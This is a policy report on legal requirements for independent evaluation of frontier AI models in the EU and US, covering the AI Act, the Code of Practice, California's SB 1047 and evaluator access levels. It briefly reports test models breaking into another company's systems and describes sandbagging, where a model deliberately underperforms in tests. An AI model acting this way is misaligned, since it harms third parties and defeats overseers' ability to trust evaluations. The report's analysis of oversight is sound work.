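# Mandatory independent evaluation of frontier AI models in the United States and the European Union

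## What independent evaluation is and who can require it

Independent evaluation of a frontier AI model is an examination of the model, or of the company that developed it, by someone outside that company. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. For years, outsiders could examine such a model closely only if its developer let them. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have begun to require outside evaluation. The EU's code of practice calls for outside testing, and an EU regulator can test models itself. Illinois will require a yearly audit of the developer, starting in 2028.

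### Frontier models and the case for an outside check

Any definition of frontier AI becomes outdated as the best systems improve. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators have preferred fixed thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. US state laws set theirs at 10^26 operations, the elementary calculations that computer chips perform. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Training computation is easy to count, and a developer can work out in advance whether a law will apply, but it is only a proxy for capability. Brundage and colleagues note that the computation a model uses while answering has grown in importance,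 and this can make a model more capable without adding to its training total.

Governments want someone other than the developer to check these models partly because the developer has a conflict of interest. It decides whether its model is safe enough to sell, and it earns nothing from the model until it decides that it is. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on a company's own safety staff to narrow their tests, or to sign off early to meet a launch date. Other industries have had similar conflicts of interest, and most did not face outside checks until after a disaster. Drug makers in the United States did not need approval before selling a drug until after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

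The developer also holds information that nobody else has about what the model was trained on, how internal tests went, and what went wrong in the laboratory. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not know of it for a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had to learn of the attack from a company blog post, as reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

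The remaining part of the case is that the victim of that attack had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A customer who distrusts a model can decline to buy it, but a hospital cannot protect itself that way from a criminal who uses the model to take down its network. The developer may bear little of the cost of such an attack.

Developers do not reject independent evaluation outright. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate. A stronger doubt is whether evaluations can show that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models itself and concedes that evaluations cannot give confident assurance of safety. A test can prove that a danger exists, but finding none may only mean that the tester looked in the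 wrong place. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

### Testing, auditing and inspecting

The word "evaluation" covers three activities, and writers disagree on what to call them. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, use "audit" for a combination of testing systems and checking company practices. Laws tend to require one or the other, so the distinction matters. An imagined model, Kestrel, can serve as an example. Its developer worries that it could help criminals break into a hospital's computer network.

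**Model evaluation** means testing a model to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator might build a replica of a hospital network with realistic security flaws, have Kestrel try to break in, and count how often it succeeds. The evaluator might then pose as a criminal and try to get the model to comply with requests it normally refuses. The result is a finding about Kestrel, for example that it took over the network in four of twenty attempts and complied with one in fifty disguised requests.

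**A compliance audit** examines whether a company obeys a law and its own safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Suppose the framework promises that the company will test every new model for hacking ability and add extra monitoring to any model that scores above a set threshold. The auditor reads the test records, compares their dates with the launch date, and asks engineers whether the monitoring was running. The auditor may never use Kestrel itself. If the company kept its promises, it passes the audit, even if it set the threshold too high and Kestrel is dangerous.

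**Inspection by a regulator** may involve the same technical work as a test, or the same reading as an audit, but the regulator can compel the developer to cooperate. A public authority can demand Kestrel's test records, obtain access to the model, run the hospital scenario or appoint experts to run it, and order the developer to fix any problems they find. The developer cannot refuse, choose a friendlier inspector or negotiate the terms.

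With private evaluators and auditors, a developer can usually do all of those things. An independent external evaluator should be free of the developer's control, but Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need the developer's goodwill to see its next model, and may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access. Some US proposals would have government license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Public agencies could do all the evaluations themselves, but they struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep pace with new models, so Brundage and colleagues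 favour private auditors under public supervision.

### What an outsider can see

How much an outside evaluator finds depends heavily on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its responses. With grey-box access they can see some of the model's inner workings, and with white-box access they can see all of them.

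The shallowest form of access is the public interface that customers use. Through it, an evaluator can find out whether an ordinary user could get Kestrel's help with an attack, and whether some trick of wording defeats its refusals. But by then the model is already on sale, and its safeguards hide what it could do without them. Limits on the number of requests can also make an evaluator miss rare failures that a patient criminal could find by trying for longer. If Kestrel produces a working attack once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who makes a hundred attempts has about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of never seeing one.

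A version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", answers the requests that the commercial version refuses. Testing it gives a much better idea of the upper limit of Kestrel's hacking ability, which is what matters if someone later defeats the safeguards or steals the model. Reasoning traces are the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They help an evaluator tell whether Kestrel failed to enter the network because it lacked the skill or declined to use it. Charnock and colleagues still class access to the helpful-only version and to reasoning traces as black-box access, since the evaluator sees only text.

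At the grey-box level, an evaluator can train a copy of Kestrel further on examples of attacks to bring out an ability that ordinary questions don't reveal. The evaluator can also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate how likely a rare behaviour is without waiting for it to occur. White-box access also includes the weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. An outsider who can work with the weights and observe the model's internal signals may find dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour that can't be found by questioning the model.

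Internal documents show what the company knew and did, which no test of the model can reveal. For example, the developer's own test reports might show that it published only the results of testing Kestrel with its safeguards on. Compliance audits depend on these documents and on the people who can explain them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing: "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

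Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Anyone who obtained Kestrel without its safeguards could use it for hacking, word probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, and the weights are the product itself. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk, for instance by having evaluators work on company premises or through a controlled connection that keeps the weights on the company's servers. These arrangements take staff time, as do long evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and often catch only the obvious weaknesses. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 still had no more access than an ordinary user.

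### Statutes, codes and bills

Whether a developer must allow independent evaluation depends on the kind of legal rule. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone it covers, and breaking it usually carries a penalty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a statute in this sense (EU lawyers call it a regulation, and it applies directly in every member country), and so is the Illinois audit law of July 2026. Some statutes about evaluators don't require developers to hire one. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that sets standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He referred the question of whether to require evaluators inside the companies to a group of experts.

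The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which asks developers to use outside evaluators, is voluntary. A developer that signs and follows it can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Developers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

A bill that the Massachusetts Senate approved in July 2026 would require developers of the most capable models to let independent evaluators check those models for catastrophic risk. The House version does not include this requirement. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the bill will lapse unless the two chambers agree on one text by January 5, 2027.

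The European Commission, the EU's executive, does most of the supervising in the EU. It proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member governments then adopt, and it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

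The United States has no single counterpart. Congress could require outside evaluation of frontier models nationwide but has not, and the states have moved first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces the New York and Illinois laws back to a 2025 California statute and uses its title to describe the thinking behind that statute. Because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, legislators trusted them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gave public bodies the means to check their claims. Congress could still override the state laws, a step called preemption.

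### Five questions to put to every rule

Two rules that both promise "independent evaluation" can have very little in common. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Whom does the rule cover? Training computation is the usual test. US state laws also single out "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model may escape the heavier duties.
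2. What does the examiner look at, the model or the company's conduct, and against whose standard? Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that even the AI Office works partly with developers' own criteria for what counts as safe. The risks in view differ too. State laws speak of catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large property damage, while the EU's term, systemic risk, also takes in large-scale harm to fundamental rights.
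3. Who does the examining, and who chooses and pays them?
4. When does it happen? A test before release can keep a dangerous model off the market. A yearly audit may arrive after the company has replaced the model in question, and a developer can alter a model the week after anyone has examined it.
5. What follows from a bad result? In the EU it can be an order to correct the problem or a fine, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Elsewhere it may be a published report, or a private one. If a rule requires someone to test Kestrel but attaches no consequence to what they find, the decision to release it stays with the developer.

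## 2023 to 2024: Europe passes the AI Act and California's audit bill is vetoed

In July 2023 a group of leading AI companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their most powerful models. Most of them already ran "red-teaming" exercises, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. But according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time they had all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

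The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the companies' commitments to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4 was not covered. The companies agreed to draw on "independent domain experts" without settling who would qualify, what access they would get, or what would happen if they found a danger. The document set no penalty for breaking the commitments. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them only until regulation on the same subjects arrived.

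### Parliament's independent experts

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and put strict rules on the risky uses. Companies that built the underlying models would have to do little more than cooperate with the businesses that used them. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, challenged this approach because one model could now serve a huge number of uses. The European Parliament responded on 14 June 2023 by adopting a text that would require developers of "foundation models" (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models) to test them for foreseeable risks with the involvement of independent experts (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*).

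Three months later, Microsoft asked the negotiators to delete the requirement for independent experts. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) argued that it would be disproportionate to apply this requirement to every foundation model, regardless of capability. It also called the requirement unworkable, because the market for such audits was new and short of expertise, and nobody had defined who counted as an independent expert. Microsoft added that it had already committed to arrange independent audits of its own most capable new models, so it was objecting to making audits mandatory. Legislators could meet the first complaint by limiting the requirement to the most capable models. The shortage of auditors was a more serious problem, although mandatory audits could also increase the supply of auditors. In contrast, *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, by RCG, a research group on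 global catastrophic risks, asked that the Act explicitly require developers of frontier models to carry out evaluations led by independent auditors.

Spain, which was chairing the Council of member governments, sought a compromise. In October it suggested regular outside red-teaming of general-purpose systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). A new AI Office would approve the testers, keep a register of them and receive their results. That would have answered Microsoft's question about who qualified. By 7 November, however, the Spanish proposal for "high-impact" models referred to "internal or qualified external red teams", according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

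France, Germany and Italy then opposed the idea of a stricter tier for some models, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* reported. The deal negotiators reached on 8 December kept the tier but dropped Parliament's requirement of independent experts. It is hard to tell how much Microsoft's lobbying contributed, since several governments had their own objections.

### The duty to evaluate in the AI Act

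The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies the stricter duties for systemic risk to models with "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Kutterer reports that negotiators had debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range.

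A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Kutterer expects any such threshold to "decay", because smaller models trained on more and better data can already outperform larger ones.

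*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of such a model to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Under paragraph 1(a), the developer must also evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, the legal term for red-teaming. The article makes the developer responsible for all this and does not mention an outside evaluator.

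The AI Act mentions independent external testing in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and explain its aims. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, explains that developers should evaluate a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". This includes adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

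Because the recital uses the word "or", a developer that tests only with its own staff has done one of the two things described. "As appropriate" makes the position less certain, because the recital does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The developer will decide first, and the Commission may later disagree. A regulator that wanted outside testers could argue that internal testing alone is not appropriate for an unusually dangerous model, or that outside testing has become part of the "state of the art" that Article 55 requires. Both arguments are plausible, but each would read into the Act a requirement that Parliament had explicitly proposed and the final text left out.

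The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documents that developers must keep. Developers of models with systemic risk must describe, "where applicable", their arrangements for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The AI Office can therefore find out whether outsiders took part, but the annex does not require outside testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* likewise concluded that the Act does not provide for external audits.

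The Act therefore requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them choose between their own staff and outsiders. Two provisions could bring in outsiders later. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, and Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the Act "relatively vague" on how developers should carry out their duties, and the code was meant to supply the detail.

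### The audit in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047, which would have made every developer of a very large model hire an outside auditor once a year. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Both chambers approved the final version at the end of August 2024.

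That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. If Kestrel, the imagined model from the previous section, took 5 × 10^25 operations and $80 million of computing to train, the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

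The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, similar to what later laws call a safety framework. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records of its tests detailed enough for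 others to repeat them. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

From 1 January 2026 the auditor would have checked compliance with all of these duties. The developer would choose the auditor and would have to show it unredacted documents. The auditor's report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
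- any violations the auditor found, with recommendations
- an assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer would publish the report with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and the state's attorney general could demand the full version.

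This was a compliance audit, and nothing in the bill required the auditor to test the model. But the audit would have gone further than checking whether a company kept its own promises, because the bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor could hardly have certified compliance without some view on whether the company's risk assessment was sound. The auditor's verdict would not have blocked a release, and could have come months after one. The bill also required a separate statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days after a model first went into use.

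The bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million. A developer that failed to hire an auditor would not have faced this penalty if no harm or imminent threat resulted, though a court could have ordered it to comply.

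Auditors could also be fined, up to $10 million for related violations, but the drafting was careless. One clause penalised auditors for breaking a paragraph about publishing the report, which was the developer's job, while the ban on knowingly misrepresenting something in the report was in the next paragraph.

### The arguments and the veto

Wiener argued that legislators should act before a disaster. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, supported the bill. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks as severe as human extinction. An audit would have given the public some information that did not come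 solely from those companies' management.

Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said that it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global centre of the industry. These objections were to the bill as a whole. Microsoft had made a more specific case against audits in Brussels a year earlier, arguing that qualified auditors were scarce and that nobody had defined who counted as one. SB 1047 partly addressed this by having a state agency write binding rules on auditors' independence and methods, but those rules were not due until January 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. Until then, auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow, and few existed in the field.

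Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without mentioning the audit. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection has some merit. The state could have revised the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed, so the bill would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. The EU had dealt with the same problem by letting the Commission designate smaller models. But the objection is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered.

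Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use resembles the Commission's original approach of 2021. It suits harms that depend on the setting, such as a bad medical decision, better than the harms SB 1047 addressed. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

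Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. Annual audit reports would have supplied some evidence, although more about companies' conduct than about their models' capabilities. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. He convened a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help design "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful corporations, and complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

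At the end of 2024, companies selling frontier models in Europe knew they would have to evaluate them from August 2025, but not whether their own staff could do all the testing. A first draft of the Code of Practice included independent testing before release, but the Code was not yet final. In the United States, neither Congress nor any state had required outside evaluation of frontier models, and developers still decided whether outsiders could test their models.

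## 2025: Europe's Code of Practice asks for outside evaluators

The AI Act left developers to choose between internal and outside testing, but a developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must bring in outside evaluators before releasing one of the most capable models, unless it can justify one of two exceptions. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047, was one of the chairs responsible for its safety and security chapter.

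### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). It would have had developers ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by testers such as the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The Decoder doubted that the AI Office had the expertise, and pointed out that any tester would learn a great deal about a developer's technology and have to keep it secret.

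The drafters included their own doubts in the draft as open questions. They asked who should count as an appropriate evaluator, when outside testing before release might be counterproductive, and how the rule could account for an evaluation industry that was still immature. Microsoft had made much the same complaint about Parliament's proposal a year earlier.

A second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third, in March 2025, made outside assessment a separate commitment. Developers would obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk before release, unless they could show that the model was sufficiently safe. The final text of 10 July 2025 also set a rule with exceptions.

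The final text is much more precise than the first draft, which relied mostly on the words "sufficient" and "as appropriate". It defines independence, lists the qualifications an evaluator needs, gives a benchmark for how long an evaluation should take, and protects outside researchers from retaliation.

Other changes favoured developers. The first draft suggested that outside experts might also review a developer's evidence and its whole safety framework, but the final rule covers only model evaluations. The final text no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester before release. Developers would originally have sent their risk report to the AI Office before the release decision, but they can now send it on the day of release, and sometimes later. Under the draft, developers were also expected to publish these reports with sensitive parts removed. The final Code calls for only a summary,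 and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Outside evaluation before release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations", so external testing can't replace the developer's own. The rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

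The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately. Every developer must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must add any others it identifies for its own model, such as a threat to fundamental rights. The developer of Kestrel, the imagined model from the earlier sections, would probably need several evaluators, since a team skilled at simulating attacks on a hospital network may know nothing about virology.

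The deadline for the outside evaluations in Appendix 3.5 comes from another part of the chapter, which requires developers to complete a full assessment of systemic risk, including the Appendix 3 evaluations, before putting a model on the market. Developers must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during training, but they don't have to involve outsiders in those. A developer could therefore use a powerful new model inside the company for months, and the model could do damage there, before the Code required an outsider to test it.

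After release, a developer must repeat the assessment if its reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold, for example because an upgrade has made the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. It can reuse earlier tests that are still valid.

An evaluator must meet three conditions to be "adequately qualified":

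- significant expertise in the risk in question, together with skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if the evaluator needs access to them

The evaluator, whether a person or an organization, must also be "independent external", which the glossary defines as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

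This rules out an evaluator that the developer owns or runs, but it is less clear whether it rules out one that the developer pays. An evaluator that earned 60 percent of its income from Kestrel's developer would surely be financially dependent on it, and one that earned 2 percent probably would not be, but the Code sets no limit. The Code also lets the developer choose the evaluator.

At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published a report on the workshop in October but says the views in it may change.

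The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a more concrete test for evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator should also keep full editorial control. By this standard, a firm could charge Kestrel's developer for an evaluation but could not also sell it a large consulting contract. The Code's definition might allow both if the firm had enough other clients.

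### Staff, time and access

Appendix 3.4 of the Code sets out what evaluation teams need, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent evaluators, because an independent evaluator with only two days and a customer account would find very little.

The teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code gives three examples of suitable experience: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, development of a widely used test, or three years of work in the field. Because these are only examples, a self-taught hacker with a good record could still qualify.

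Evaluators need enough time to design, debug and run their tests and to analyse the results. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, one week more than the period Charnock and colleagues found too short. The 20-day figure is an example, not a fixed minimum, but a developer that allowed one week would have to explain why that was enough.

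Under the Code's access rules, evaluators should, "as appropriate", get the model's reasoning traces, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and information about its internal workings. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must provide relevant information such as past test results, plus enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineering support to find software bugs that make the model look weaker than it is.

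For Kestrel, this could mean an evaluator gets the "helpful-only" version, sees why it gave up on a break-in, and runs the hospital scenario hundreds of times. The Code also requires evaluators to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant criminals could. If a criminal group could train Kestrel further on examples of attacks, evaluators should do the same. They should also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test.

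How much of this access an evaluator gets depends heavily on the meaning of "appropriate". The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. It then defines "best practice" as the methods developers themselves accept as best, so if they all gave outsiders shallow access, each could cite the others to justify it. According to a recital in the same chapter, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice. Researchers have since proposed specific levels of access to match these terms.

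Developers can take account of the security risk that deeper access creates, and can require background checks on people who might gain access to the unreleased weights. But they may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model, or what it answers, without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a developer could learn the test questions and train the next model to pass.

### Outside evaluators after release

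Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers models already on the market. The developer must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning traces, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Here, outsiders can apply for access, and the developer must publish its selection criteria. A university group with a new idea for testing Kestrel could apply even if the developer had never heard of the group. The developer can still refuse, and it may set stricter criteria and security measures for the version without safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate".

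The final text protects these evaluators more strongly than the first draft did, which mentioned assurances against retaliation only as a possibility. A developer may not take legal or technical action against evaluators because of their tests or publications. It could not, for instance, sue the university group or close its account for reporting that Kestrel's safeguards were easy to defeat. The conditions are that evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and that they must follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

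That procedure can't let the developer delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would increase the danger. Six weeks should be enough to fix many faults, but some weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. A developer might then argue that publication would be dangerous for as long as the model was on sale.

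### What developers must report

Samwald and colleagues also require a model report, which the developer gives to the AI Office and which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Several parts of it concern outside evaluators. The developer must:

- describe the access and resources that the evaluators received, or have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly
- include any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
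- explain its choice of evaluator by reference to the required qualifications
- explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model
- if no outsider took part, show which exception applied

The second item comes with a safeguard for evaluators, who must be able to keep control over the publication of their findings. The fourth makes a bad result harder to ignore. If an evaluator found that Kestrel took over the hospital network in half of its attempts, the developer would have to record what it did about that finding, though it could still release the model. The Code forbids a release if the risks are unacceptable, but the developer sets and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena makes a related complaint that developers don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions.

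The AI Office may also receive the evidence after a model's release. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it first provides an interim version. That version must explain how outsiders influenced the decision, but it doesn't have to include their reports or justify having used none.

### When a developer can go without outsiders

The first exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must know the reference model well, for example because it built the model itself, and must have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

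The new model must meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. It must present no foreseeable risk scenario that is materially different. It must score no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

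Suppose Kestrel has been through the full assessment, including outside evaluation, and its developer now wants to sell Kestrel Mini, a smaller version that costs a tenth as much to run. On a quick hacking benchmark, Kestrel succeeds in 20 percent of attempts and Mini in 10 percent. Mini also scores lower on biology, manipulation and the abilities relevant to loss of control. The developer claims the exception for all four risks.

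The claim looks sound for biology, but for cyberattacks it is weaker than it appears from the scores. A criminal with a fixed budget could make ten times as many attempts with Mini, each half as likely to succeed, and so expect five times as many successful break-ins. A developer that took the first test seriously would have to consider whether cheap, large-scale attacks were a materially different scenario. If so, Mini would need outside evaluation for cyberattacks even though it was less capable at hacking.

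Now suppose the developer builds Kestrel 2, which succeeds in 35 percent of attempts on the same benchmark but is no better at biology than Kestrel. The comparison is made risk by risk, so the developer can't use the exception for cyberattacks but may be able to use it for biological weapons.

The second exception is for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still finds no one, it can go ahead without an evaluator, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

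Suppose the developer plans to release Kestrel 2 on 1 October and opens a call for evaluators on 1 June. Three groups respond. One has poor information security, and another belongs to a company in which the developer has a controlling stake. The third is qualified and independent but has no free staff until November. The developer declares that its search has failed.

It can certainly reject the first two. The third is harder to reject, because the Code doesn't settle whether a developer must delay a release until it finds a suitable evaluator. The developer can argue that it searched early and failed to appoint anyone in time. The AI Office could answer that four months' notice was too short for a model this capable, or that a qualified evaluator was available but the developer chose to keep its launch date.

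Even if the exception applied, the developer would need a wider safety margin than usual because outsiders had not confirmed its results. Under the Code, the developer decides how much wider. Suppose its safety framework requires extra safeguards before release for any model that succeeds in more than 40 percent of attempts. Kestrel 2 succeeded in 35 percent, but an outside team might have achieved a higher rate. With the wider margin, the developer might have to add the safeguards anyway.

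### Could the exceptions swallow the rule?

In both cases the developer is the first to judge its own claim. It runs the benchmarks used to determine whether outside evaluation is required, and it conducts the search for evaluators, which may find none. A developer that wanted to avoid outside evaluation could choose an easy comparison or offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

If Mini could serve as the reference for a third model, and that model for a fourth, small increases might add up to a large one without any outsider having tested for it. The Code doesn't address this explicitly, but it refers to parts of the full assessment that a model relying on the exception has been "exempted" from. This suggests that such a model hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't become a reference itself. That seems the better reading, but the AI Office would have to enforce it.

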